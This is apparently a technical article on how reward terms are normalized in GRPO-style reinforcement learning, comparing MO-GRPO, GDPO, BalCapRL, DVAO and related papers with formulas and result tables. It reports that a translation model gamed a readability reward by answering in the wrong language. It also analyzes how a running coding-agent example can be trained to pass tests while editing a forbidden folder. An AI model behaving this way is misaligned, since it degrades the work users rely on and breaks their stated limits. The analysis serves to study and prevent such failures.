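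An effective weight describes how a term enters the advantage. It doesn't reveal whether the responses that training reinforces actually score well on that term, which also depends on the other terms. Ichihara and colleagues address this second question in Theorem 1 of *MO-GRPO*. For an unweighted sum and a very large group, the correlation between a term and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+X_k}{\sigma\,\sigma_k},\qquad X_k=\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(R_k,R_j)$$

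where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the term and $\sigma$ that of the sum. The proof is short. The advantage is the sum after a shift and a change of scale, so a term has the same correlation with both. The covariance of a term with the sum is the term's own variance plus its covariances with all the others, which is the numerator. Dr. GRPO's advantage differs only in scale, and the team's Theorem 3 accordingly gives it the same correlation.

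If the terms are uncorrelated, $X_k$ is zero and the correlation is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, which is the effective weight when the nominal weights are 1. For correlated terms with any weights, the result can be written with $\rho_{jk}$, the correlation between two terms:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k,A)=e_k+\sum_{j\neq k}\rho_{jk}\,e_j$$

The first part comes from the term itself, and the second from its correlation with the other terms. For a term with a small effective weight, the second part can easily be larger. In the earlier example, the tests and the judge have spreads of 0.5 and 0.05. If attempts that pass the tests tend to overstep the user's limits, the two terms could have a correlation of −0.3. The judge's effective weight would still be 0.10, but its correlation with the advantage would be −0.21. On average, training would then favour responses with lower judge scores, even though the judge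 has a positive weight. In this example, any correlation between the two terms below −0.1 makes the judge's correlation with the advantage negative. If the correlation between the terms is +0.3 instead, the judge's correlation with the advantage is +0.39, and judge scores can rise during training mainly because responses that pass the tests also tend to have higher judge scores.

The four web-shop attempts contain an actual reversal of this kind.

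| Term | Nominal weight | Spread | Effective weight | Correlation with advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| Judge | 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 | +0.58 |
| Penalty | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.12 |

The penalty's correlation is negative because the only attempt that edited `payments/` also fixed the bug and received a positive advantage. The correlation becomes positive once the penalty's weight exceeds about 0.63.

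Ichihara and colleagues note that when groups are finite, these correlations vary randomly from one group to the next. The variation is large in groups of eight. If the tests and the judge are independent and four of the eight attempts pass, their correlation falls below −0.1 by chance in roughly 40% of groups. A term with a tenth of the other's influence is therefore reinforced in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one, and its effect shows only over many groups.

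### A test with three noisy rewards

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the problem on a multi-armed bandit, a task in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, here 50, and receives noisy rewards. Each option had a true value $\mu$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each choice earned three rewards. The first and third were $\mu$ plus noise, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 respectively. The second was $\mu$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of the first reward, which made the first and second rewards negatively correlated. A small neural network learned from groups of eight choices over 5,000 steps, with five random seeds.

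GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all. Normalizing each term separately, the remedy proposed in *MO-GRPO*, improved all three rewards and led to a better policy sooner. Dr. GRPO had the same problem as GRPO, which fits the algebra, since both mix the terms in the same proportions.

The rewards in this test don't conflict, however, because the expected value of each one rises with $\mu$, so the same option is best for all three. Joint normalization loses information here. When the learner still chooses at random, differences in $\mu$ account for only about 9% of the variance of the summed reward, and the noise in the first reward accounts for most of the rest. The test was designed so that the most variable reward was also the least reliable. In a coding agent, by contrast, a fairly dependable test suite may vary more than an unreliable judge. The bandit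 therefore supports the claim that high-variance terms dominate, but it doesn't show what happens when two goals conflict.

### Readable translations in the wrong language

The translation experiments come closer to a real conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models of about three billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese, and two of them to translate English into Chinese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was readability, measured with jReadability for Japanese and TRank for Chinese. Because TRank rates difficulty, the team reversed its sign. They added the two rewards with equal weights.

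Each cell of the table gives a BLEURT score, a readability score and a win rate against the untrained model, in that order. Higher BLEURT and jReadability scores are better, and lower TRank scores mean easier text. The win rates are based on GPT-4o-mini's judgments and were not part of the reward.

| Model and target language | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Per-term normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
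| Sarashina, Japanese | 0.66 / 0.70 / 50% | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 0.67 / 0.66 / 50% | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 0.65 / 0.67 / 50% | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 0.73 / −2.73 / 50% | 0.71 / −3.20 / 53.9% | 0.73 / −2.98 / 62.4% | 0.73 / −2.85 / 68.1% |
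| Llama, Chinese | 0.69 / −2.44 / 50% | 0.62 / −2.98 / 33.2% | 0.60 / −3.15 / 28.3% | 0.71 / −2.55 / 71.7% |

In all five cases, GRPO made the text more readable and the translation less accurate. Llama's Japanese readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and some of its outputs were no longer in Japanese. It answered one English sentence with a simplified English version, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for quality, or 1.56 in total. A Japanese translation of the same sentence, by the model trained with per-term normalization, scored 0.40 and 0.69, or 1.09. If both outputs had appeared in one group, GRPO and Dr. GRPO would each have reinforced the English one more strongly, because both methods keep the sum's equal weighting of readability and quality points.

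The spreads the team measured on the test data fit this account. For Japanese, readability scores varied 2.2 to 3.4 times as much as BLEURT scores, depending on the model and the kind of text. At a ratio of 3, uncorrelated terms with equal nominal weights would have effective weights of 0.95 for readability and 0.32 for BLEURT. For Chinese, where TRank has a much wider scale, the ratio was between about 11 and 24 in the cases where both spreads are known. These figures compare translations of different sentences, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within a group. But readability also varied more than BLEURT throughout the training curves for Sarashina.

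Most of the harm to Llama came from the combination of a dominant readability term and an easy way to exploit it, which was to write in another language. Qwen's Chinese scores had about the same imbalance as Llama's, yet its BLEURT score fell by only 0.02. Even before training, an automatic language detector classified 14.7% of Llama's supposedly Chinese outputs as another language. GRPO raised that share to 68.7% and Dr. GRPO to 70.7%, while per-term normalization lowered it to 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for any output not in Chinese cut the share under GRPO to 1.2%, restored BLEURT to 0.70, and raised the win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, even though the penalty made the readability term vary even more relative to BLEURT. With the same penalty, per-term normalization reached a win rate of 74.0%.

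A further run suggests that the mismatch in scales let readability dominate. The team estimated each term's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used these fixed values instead of the group's own statistics. The model trained on Japanese then showed no sign of exploiting the readability score, and the results were only slightly worse than with per-term normalization.

Larger groups made GRPO favor readability over BLEURT more strongly. When the team trained Sarashina with two, four and six responses per prompt, readability rose from 0.77 to 0.83 and 0.87, while BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.65 and 0.64. A larger group gives a less noisy estimate of the advantage, so training can follow the summed reward more closely, even where its terms are badly balanced. The effect was weaker in larger models. The eight-billion-parameter Llama gained 0.03 in readability and lost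 0.02 in BLEURT, and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen gained 0.03 in readability without losing any BLEURT. All of these results come from automatic measures, and the team did not ask people to rate the translations.

Dr. GRPO did noticeably better than GRPO on Japanese, even though both use the same mix. The two differed only in the division by the spread, because the software version the team used for Dr. GRPO kept the division by length. A likely explanation is the KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.04 in all the translation runs. The penalty is not part of the advantage, so larger advantages give the reward more influence relative to it. The Japanese reward terms had spreads well below 1, so dividing by the spread enlarged the advantages. Without that division, the KL penalty counted for more and kept the models closer to where they started. The Chinese readability score had a spread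 of around 1 or more, so the division should matter less there, and for Llama both versions failed about equally badly. Qwen's Chinese results fit this explanation less well, since Dr. GRPO again stayed closer to the untrained model.

The team's last experiment, on general instructions, shows that dropping the division can also push a model further towards the dominant term. One reward was a reward model's score for the response, and the other was highest for responses within 10% of the length of a reference answer. The two conflict because this reward model tends to prefer longer responses. Under GRPO, Qwen's reward-model score rose from 5.55 to 5.81 and its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Under Dr. GRPO, the changes were larger, to 6.24 and 0.34, and Llama followed the same pattern. Dropping the division would have this effect if the reward model's scores vary by more than one point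 within a group, because the division then shrinks the advantages. Here the graded quality score outweighed the length rule, so joint normalization favours the term with the largest product of weight and spread, even when a program can't check that term.

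## What changes when each term is normalized separately?

When each term is normalized separately, a term's spread no longer affects its effective weight, which depends only on the nominal weight. Two published methods, MO-GRPO (Ichihara and colleagues) and GDPO (Liu and colleagues), normalize terms this way.

### The procedure

Both methods standardize each term within the group and add the weighted results, with all weights equal to 1 in MO-GRPO. GDPO then pools these sums over all prompts in the batch and standardizes them once more:

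$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i^{\text{per-term}}-\bar A_{\text{batch}}}{s_{\text{batch}}+\epsilon}$$

The rest of GRPO is unchanged. The sums within every group average to zero, so the batch mean is already zero and the batch step only divides all advantages in the batch by one number. This doesn't change the balance between terms or between prompts. Liu and colleagues added the step so that the advantages don't grow with the number of terms. Without it, two uncorrelated terms of weight 1 give advantages with a spread of 1.41, and three give 1.73. Some of their runs without the batch step failed to converge.

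The step has a side effect when many groups show no variation. Their zero advantages lower the batch's standard deviation, which enlarges the other groups' advantages. If three quarters of the groups in a batch are constant, the advantages in the remaining quarter are twice as large as they would be if every group varied.

The four attempts at the web-shop bug get different results under the two kinds of normalization. The weights are again 1 for the tests, 1 for the judge and 0.5 for the penalty. The per-term column shows the result before any batch step.

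| Attempt | Tests | Judge | Penalty × 0.5 | Per-term advantage | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixes the bug, edits `payments/` | +1.00 | −0.12 | −0.87 | +0.02 | +0.2 |
| B: fixes the bug, leaves `payments/` alone | +1.00 | +0.35 | +0.29 | +1.64 | +1.4 |
| C: keeps to every limit, does not fix the bug | −1.00 | +1.27 | +0.29 | +0.56 | −0.2 |
| D: does not fix the bug, a large and messy change | −1.00 | −1.50 | +0.29 | −2.21 | −1.4 |

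Attempt C, which respected the user's limits but failed the tests, goes from slightly discouraged to clearly reinforced, while Attempt A's advantage drops to almost zero. Under joint normalization, the tests had more than twice the judge's influence in this group. Now the two have equal influence. The penalty still has little effect, since its correlation with the advantage rises only from −0.12 to about zero.

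### Equal influence, for uncorrelated terms

Theorem 2 of *MO-GRPO* gives the correlation between a term and the per-term advantage, for $K$ terms of weight 1 and a very large group:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_k,A)=\frac{1+Z_k}{\sqrt{K+Y}}$$

Here $Z_k$ is the sum of term $k$'s correlations with the other terms, and $Y$ is the sum of the correlations over all ordered pairs of different terms. The proof is similar to the one for joint normalization. Every standardized term has variance 1, so the covariance of term $k$ with the sum is $1+Z_k$, and the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{K+Y}$.

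If the terms are uncorrelated, $Z_k$ and $Y$ are zero and every term has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.71 for two terms and 0.58 for three. Ichihara and colleagues simulate two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. When the rewards are independent, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98 under joint normalization, and both are 0.71 under per-term normalization.

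Correlated terms are a partial exception. With two terms whose correlation is $\rho$, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ for both, so neither term can correlate negatively with the advantage. In the earlier example, the tests and a judge with a small spread had a correlation of −0.3. Joint normalization gave the judge a correlation of −0.21 with the advantage, so training favoured lower judge scores on average. Per-term normalization gives both the judge and the tests a correlation of +0.59 with the advantage.

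The protection no longer holds once there is a third term. Suppose an intent term has a correlation of −0.6 with both the tests and a bonus for short answers, while the tests and the bonus are uncorrelated. The intent term's $Z_k$ is then −1.2, and its correlation with the advantage is −0.26, while the other two terms each have a correlation of +0.52. Ichihara and colleagues write in their abstract that the method makes all reward functions contribute evenly. The theorem supports this for uncorrelated terms but not for a case like this one. A developer who adds several terms that conflict with the user's limits can still train the model to overstep them.

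The denominator of the formula also matters because it is the spread of the advantages within the group. For two terms it is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, which is 1.73 at a correlation of +0.5 and 1 at −0.5. Under joint normalization, every group whose total reward varies has a spread of exactly 1. Per-term normalization therefore gives more weight to prompts on which finishing the task and following the instructions go together than to prompts on which the two conflict. GDPO's batch step preserves that difference.

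### Rescaling a term changes nothing

Replacing a reward $r$ with $ar+b$, where $a$ is positive, leaves its standardized scores unchanged, because subtracting the group mean cancels $b$ and dividing by the spread cancels $a$. Proposition 1 of *MO-GRPO* guarantees only that the order of the responses stays the same, but the formula implies that the advantages are identical too. According to Proposition 2, GRPO and Dr. GRPO lack this property.

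With per-term normalization, a developer can replace a judge that rates from 1 to 10 with one that rates from 0 to 1 without changing the weight, provided the new scores are a linear rescaling of the old ones. Without it, the web-shop developer had to raise the weight from 1 to 4 to keep the same priorities after switching to a judge with a narrower range of scores. If a judge compresses only the top of its scale, or a developer passes the scores through a sigmoid, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores change. Normalization doesn't correct for this, so the advantage changes too.

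Implementations add a small constant to each divisor to avoid 0/0, which slightly limits the guarantee. The constant has no noticeable effect on a term with a spread of 0.2, but it shrinks a term whose spread is close to the constant.

### The price is a moving exchange rate

Under joint normalization, a raw point on one term has a fixed value relative to a raw point on another. When each term is normalized separately, one more raw point on term $k$ adds $w_k/s_k$ to the advantage, holding the group's statistics fixed. The relative value of points on two terms therefore depends on both terms' spreads and differs from prompt to prompt.

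For a term that is either 0 or 1, the effect has a simple form. If a share $p$ of the group meets the criterion, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the advantage gap between meeting the criterion and missing it, at weight 1, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The gap is smallest, at 2, when half of the responses meet the criterion, and rises to 4.13 when one in 16 does. The same factor causes the question-level difficulty bias in ordinary GRPO with a single reward, where it multiplies the whole advantage and changes how much a prompt counts. With separate normalization, it multiplies one term, so it also changes how much that term counts relative to the others.

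The next table shows the effect for a group of 16 attempts when the tests and the judge have equal weights and the judge's scores have a spread of 0.05.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage gap between passing and failing | Judge points that make up for a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 12 or 4 | 2.31 | 0.12 |
| 14 or 2 | 3.02 | 0.15 |
| 15 or 1 | 4.13 | 0.21 |

Under joint normalization, the last column would be 1 in every row. With separate normalization and a pass rate of one half, the result depends on the spread of the judge's scores. If the spread is 0.22, as in the group of four attempts, an attempt needs a judge's score 0.43 points higher to make up for a failed test. If the spread is 0.02, it needs only 0.04 points. So when all attempts at a prompt follow the user's wishes about equally well, a tiny difference in the judge's score can cancel a failed test.

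When each term is normalized separately, the penalty for breaking a rule grows as breaches become rarer in the group. Suppose half of the 16 attempts pass the tests and one breaks the rule against editing `payments/`. With a weight of 0.5, the breach lowers that attempt's advantage by 2.07, slightly more than the 2.00 that passing the tests adds. If four of the 16 edit the folder, each breach lowers the advantage by only 1.15, so an attempt that passes the tests but breaks the rule ranks above one that fails and obeys, other things being equal. The weights make passing the tests count twice as much as a breach, and joint normalization would keep that ratio in both groups.

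Rare successes gain weight in the same way. When only one of 16 attempts passes, its standardized test result is +3.87, and the other 15 get −0.26 each. The lowest of 16 normally distributed judge scores is typically about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the passing attempt will usually be reinforced even if the judge rates it worst. Per-term normalization therefore favours whichever criterion the group rarely meets or rarely misses, whether that is the task or the instructions.

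### Does joint normalization collapse different rewards?

Liu and colleagues justify GDPO with a different argument, that joint normalization loses information by mapping different reward combinations to the same advantages. In their example with two responses and two 0-or-1 rewards, the totals can form six pairs, ignoring order, but joint normalization produces only two sets of advantages, zeros for equal totals and (−0.71, +0.71) for unequal ones. GDPO turns (0, 2) into (−1.41, +1.41), which they consider right because the better response satisfies two criteria instead of one.

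The example is correct, but it shows a difference in size, not direction. Both methods reinforce the same response in every pair. Separate normalization changes only how strongly this prompt counts compared with others, and leaving out the division has the same effect. In the case most relevant to competing goals, one response earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second. Their totals are equal, and GDPO, like the other method, gives both responses zero.

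The January 2026 text of *GDPO* makes a stronger claim about the example with three responses, in which the first reward is (1, 1, 0), the second is (0, 0, 1) and joint normalization gives zeros. GDPO, according to that text, would give non-zero advantages. The formula gives something else:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, standardized | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
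| Second reward, standardized | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Sum at equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reward is 1 minus the first, so its standardized values are the negatives of the first's, and with equal weights the two cancel in a group of any size. With unequal weights they don't cancel, but the weighted totals then differ too, so joint normalization also produces an update. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of case as an illustration in the lay summary on the paper's ICML 2026 page. They describe an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one, which GRPO can give identical scores. In a group with only these two kinds of response, GDPO with equal weights also gives them identical scores.

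Per-term normalization does break some ties. One example is the tie in the earlier group, where half of the attempts pass the tests, edit `payments/` and get 0.5 from the judge, while the other half fail, leave the folder alone and get the full mark. With weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, per-term normalization gives the attempts that pass −0.5 and the others +0.5. The attempts that respect the user's limits come out ahead because they score higher on two of the three terms. The result would be the same if the judge had rated the two kinds of attempt 0.98 and 1.00, since within such a group only the direction of each difference matters.

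*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method from Apple for training models to describe images, extends the collapse argument to graded scores. Its Proposition 1 considers one response in a group of at least three, with the other responses fixed. Under joint normalization, the response's advantage depends only on its total reward, so all combinations of scores with the same total get the same advantage. Per-term normalization generally gives them different advantages. In the paper's example, the other two responses score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). If the third response scores either (0.6, 0.6) or (0.9, 0.3), its total is 1.2 and joint normalization gives it an advantage of 1.37. Per-term normalization gives it 0.44 for the first pair of scores and 0.34 for the second.

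The proposition is true, but it describes what adding rewards means. A developer who uses a weighted sum treats responses with equal totals as equally good. Whether telling them apart helps depends on where the extra distinctions come from, and a small example suggests caution. Suppose one reward is for passing the tests and the other is for keeping to the limits, with equal weights.

| Group of four | Meets both | Tests only | Limits only |
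|---|---|---|---|
| One meets both, two tests only, one limits only | +1.58 | −0.42 | −0.73 |
| One meets both, one tests only, two limits only | +1.58 | −0.73 | −0.42 |

In both groups, joint normalization gives +1.73 to the response that meets both criteria and −0.58 to each of the others. Per-term normalization produces three distinct values instead of two, but the order of the lower two depends on what else the model sampled, so the same partial success ranks second in one group and last in the other.

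Liu and colleagues count distinct advantage values as the number of responses or rewards grows. GDPO produces far more than standard GRPO, while GRPO without division produces only slightly more than standard GRPO. The count is a weak measure of quality because adding random noise to the rewards would also raise it. A stronger argument for per-term normalization is that developers often choose equal weights without deciding that one raw point of each term is worth the same. When two responses then tie in total reward, the tie reflects the terms' arbitrary scales. Breaking it may help, but experiments are needed to show how often.

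### Equal weights in tool calling, mathematics and coding

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of normalization on three tasks, with all weights set to 1. The first task was tool calling, in which a model handles a request by picking functions and filling in their arguments. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. The format reward was 1 if a response had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, based on how well the tool names, argument names and argument values matched a reference. The averages below come from five runs, tested on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

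| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, joint normalization | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, joint without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, joint normalization | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures, clearly for the smaller model and slightly for the larger one. The correctness reward spans six points and the format reward one, so equal nominal weights gave correctness much more influence under joint normalization. Because all the runs kept those ranges, they can't show how much of the benefit came from standardizing within each group and how much came from putting the two rewards on a common scale, which dividing correctness by six would also have done.

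Without division, the model's correctness reward in training ended up about as high as GDPO's, but the model never learned the format. Within a group, this version gives the terms the same relative weights as ordinary GRPO, so the balance between them can't explain the drop from 76% to 0%. The cause must be how much each prompt counts or the overall size of the updates. A plausible explanation is that division gives full-size updates to groups in which only the format varies, as it did for the judge on prompts that every attempt solved. Without division, the larger correctness differences in other groups would outweigh the format differences in these. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability.

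For mathematics, they trained three models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. One reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Both rewards are binary and have the same range, so their spreads differ only because responses meet the two criteria at different rates. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 (an American school competition) and the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

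| Model | Untrained | Joint normalization | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

On AIME, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training, because the models had to give up long reasoning. GDPO's lead of 6.3 points for the smallest model therefore reflects a smaller loss of accuracy. Its leads of 2 to 3 points for the other two models amount to less than one problem, since AIME 2024 has only 30, although averaging 16 answers per problem removes some of the noise. Over all five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten of 15 comparisons, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. It had fewer overlong responses in all 15.

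The binary-gap formula may explain that consistency. Both methods reached a nearly full length reward within about 100 steps, after which overlong responses were rare. If one response of 16 exceeds the limit and half of them are correct, GDPO's penalty is 4.13 for exceeding the limit and 2 for a wrong answer, whereas joint normalization penalizes both equally. GDPO therefore discourages rare violations of the length limit more strongly. In the training runs for the 1.5B model, the longest response in each batch grew sharply after about 400 steps under joint normalization but kept shrinking under GDPO. The correctness reward had dipped early under both methods, and it began to fall again under joint normalization at about the same point. Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length, with uneven results.

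The coding experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model, 24,000 problems and up to three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward, and a reward for code that runs without errors. Each cell lists the result with joint normalization first and the result with GDPO second.

| Benchmark | Pass rate, two rewards | Over the limit, two rewards | Pass rate, three rewards | Over the limit, three rewards | Code with errors, three rewards |
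|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% → 68.3% | 5.2% → 5.0% | 68.1% → 67.8% | 11.2% → 8.5% | 20.3% → 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% → 65.8% | 14.2% → 14.3% | 65.6% → 65.6% | 19.3% → 15.8% | 3.9% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% → 71.2% | 18.1% → 18.4% | 69.5% → 69.4% | 16.9% → 13.6% | 2.5% → 1.8% |
| Taco | 45.1% → 48.4% | 11.8% → 10.8% | 44.4% → 45.1% | 14.7% → 10.6% | 30.0% → 28.0% |

With two rewards, normalizing each term separately improved task success but hardly changed length. With three, it improved length and error-free code while the pass rate hardly changed. So per-term normalization did not consistently favor either the task or the constraints. These runs are also weak evidence about competing goals, because only programs that passed every test could receive the length reward, which ties it to the task-success term.

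### Comparisons by other teams

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of the order of operations. It trains models on mathematics problems without an answer key, using two rewards weighted 0.5 each. The first is agreement (the share of sampled responses that reach the same final answer) plus a small bonus for the answer format. The second is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform, and so rewards confidence. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, while self-certainty depends on vocabulary size and varies much more.

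The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model twice, changing only whether the reward terms were normalized before or after being added together. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0% with per-term normalization and 69.4% with joint normalization. By step 280, it had fallen to 67.2% with per-term normalization and 46.5% with joint normalization. Per-term normalization also did better on the two other benchmarks in the comparison.

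Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward drove the update by computing the gradient of its part of the loss with respect to the token log-probabilities. Under joint normalization, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the one from agreement throughout training. Under per-term normalization, the two were of the same order of magnitude, with agreement slightly ahead. This is direct evidence for the formula's prediction that, when nominal weights are equal, each reward's influence is proportional to its spread.

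The accuracy results are less certain because each comes from a single run, without repeats from other random seeds. The updates were also probably somewhat smaller under per-term normalization, since two uncorrelated standardized terms with weights of 0.5 have a combined standard deviation of 0.71. The paper reports a standard deviation of about 1 for the advantages in both versions, which would rule out a difference in update size. Per-term normalization was bound to help in this case because it gave more influence to agreement, which self-certainty had outweighed. When the same model was trained on self-certainty alone, it learned to repeat a confident template of about 100 tokens that never reached an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero. Normalization was not enough by itself, however. Both versions in the comparison included an extra penalty on the 2% of tokens most responsible for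 the loss of variety. Without that penalty, accuracy in a run with per-term normalization collapsed from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

*BalCapRL* is closer to a graded intent term, since language models score all three of its rewards. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The first is the share of a caption's statements that are visible in the image, the second is the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covers, and the third is the quality of its language. The language score drops to zero if the caption is too short or too long relative to the reference. Ye and colleagues weighted the three rewards equally and obtained these results for a three-billion-parameter model. DCScore measures correctness and coverage, CaptionQA measures how useful the caption is for answering questions, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

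| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Joint normalization | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Per-term normalization | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Per-term, without the coverage reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |

Joint normalization made the model worse than no training at all, and changing the normalization had a far larger effect than removing one of the three rewards. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor result to the loss of fine distinctions between rewards, but their other runs suggest a more concrete explanation. When they removed the lower limit on length, captions shrank to about 80 tokens and DCScore fell to about 39, apparently because a short caption offers fewer chances for a mistake. The run with joint normalization had similar results, so the length condition on the language score may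 have carried too little weight to prevent this, even though all three rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion language model, which fills in several tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. It rewarded correctness, scored as −1 or 1 on mathematics, and speed, measured as the number of tokens produced per pass through the network. On GSM8K, the full method reached 90.3% accuracy at 5.58 tokens per pass. Without per-term normalization, both fell, to 85.3% and 4.96.

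Hu and colleagues also measure collapse, using the share of response pairs within a group whose advantages differ by less than a small threshold. Per-term normalization lowered this collapse ratio substantially, but the ratio largely reflects the effective weight of the speed term. Two responses with the same correctness differ only in speed, and under joint normalization their advantages differ by the speed gap divided by the spread of the total reward. Per-term normalization divides the same gap by the smaller spread of speed alone, so fewer pairs fall below the threshold. A lower collapse ratio therefore means the finer-grained term has gained influence, which is desirable only if that term should have more influence.

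In all these comparisons, the baseline adds raw rewards with equal weights, regardless of their spreads. Within a single group, normalizing each term separately is the same as dividing each term's weight by its spread and normalizing jointly, apart from the overall size of the advantages. A developer could approximate per-term normalization by measuring typical spreads once and correcting the weights, which would also keep the exchange rate between terms constant. These comparisons therefore do not show how much of the reported gain comes from correcting the scales at all, and how much from correcting them again for every prompt.

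## When has separate normalization failed, and do adaptive weights repair it?

Per-term normalization gives a term the same spread whether the responses differ a lot on it or hardly at all. Once nearly every response satisfies the term, the remaining differences may be noise, but they keep their full influence on the update. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a group of four responses. The nearly satisfied term is a format score, on which one response is 0.05 above average, one is 0.05 below and two are in between. On correctness, one response is better than the other three, which tie. Standardizing turns the 0.05 differences in format into 1.41 and −1.41, and gives the most correct response 1.73 for correctness and the others −0.58. If the most correct response has the lowest format score, its advantage is 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32. The response with the best format gets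 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83, so it ranks above the most correct one.

Joint normalization can fail in a similar way, but only when the useful differences are as small as the noise. In another example from He and colleagues, format scores vary by 0.03 in either direction, and one response has begun to make progress on correctness, scoring 0.04 while the rest score 0. That response also has the worst format, so the two differences cancel and its advantage is zero, while the response with the best format gets +1.63.

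Whether the stretching is a fault depends on whether the remaining differences are meaningful. A format score of 0.97 instead of 1.00 may mean nothing. But if one attempt in 16 edits `payments/`, that difference is real, and the developer may want to penalize it heavily.

### A collapse on length-limited mathematics

In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud (2026) report the most serious failure of separate normalization. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 17,000 mathematics problems with two rewards. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Each had a weight of 0.5. Each cell in the table below gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks and the share of responses within the token limit.

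| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.78% / 90.41% | 33.31% / 94.28% |
| Correctness reward only | 39.91% / 77.84% | 52.57% / 63.47% |
| Joint normalization | 38.99% / 96.39% | 46.26% / 98.71% |
| Per-term normalization | 38.75% / 96.23% | 45.42% / 98.84% |
| GDPO | 13.41% / 97.81% | 14.69% / 99.99% |
| DVAO | 42.19% / 99.91% | 47.49% / 99.92% |

GDPO left both models much less accurate than before training. The 8B model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 69.20% to 35.07%, and it solved no problems on AIME 2025. This looks like the suspected weakness, since the models already met the length limit more than 90% of the time and training sacrificed correct answers to raise that rate to nearly 100%.

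Stretching a nearly satisfied length reward can't be the whole cause of the collapse, because the runs in the per-term row stretched it just as much and ended close to joint normalization. As Jiang and colleagues describe the two methods, per-term normalization and GDPO standardize correctness and length in the same way within each group, but GDPO then divides all advantages in the batch by their common standard deviation.

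### Is the batch step to blame?

The batch step changes only the size of the updates, making them larger when many groups show no variation. If the weights are 0.5 and only one reward varies, in only a tenth of the groups, the step makes the advantages more than six times as large. Jiang and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor would mostly cancel. A factor that changes quickly from batch to batch would not, so the step could plausibly destabilize training.

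By contrast, some runs by Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, failed to converge without the batch step. Their mathematics experiments used the same 4,000-token limit and showed no such collapse.

| | GDPO experiments | DVAO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base and 8B-Base |
| Overlong responses before training | 33–63% | 6–10% |
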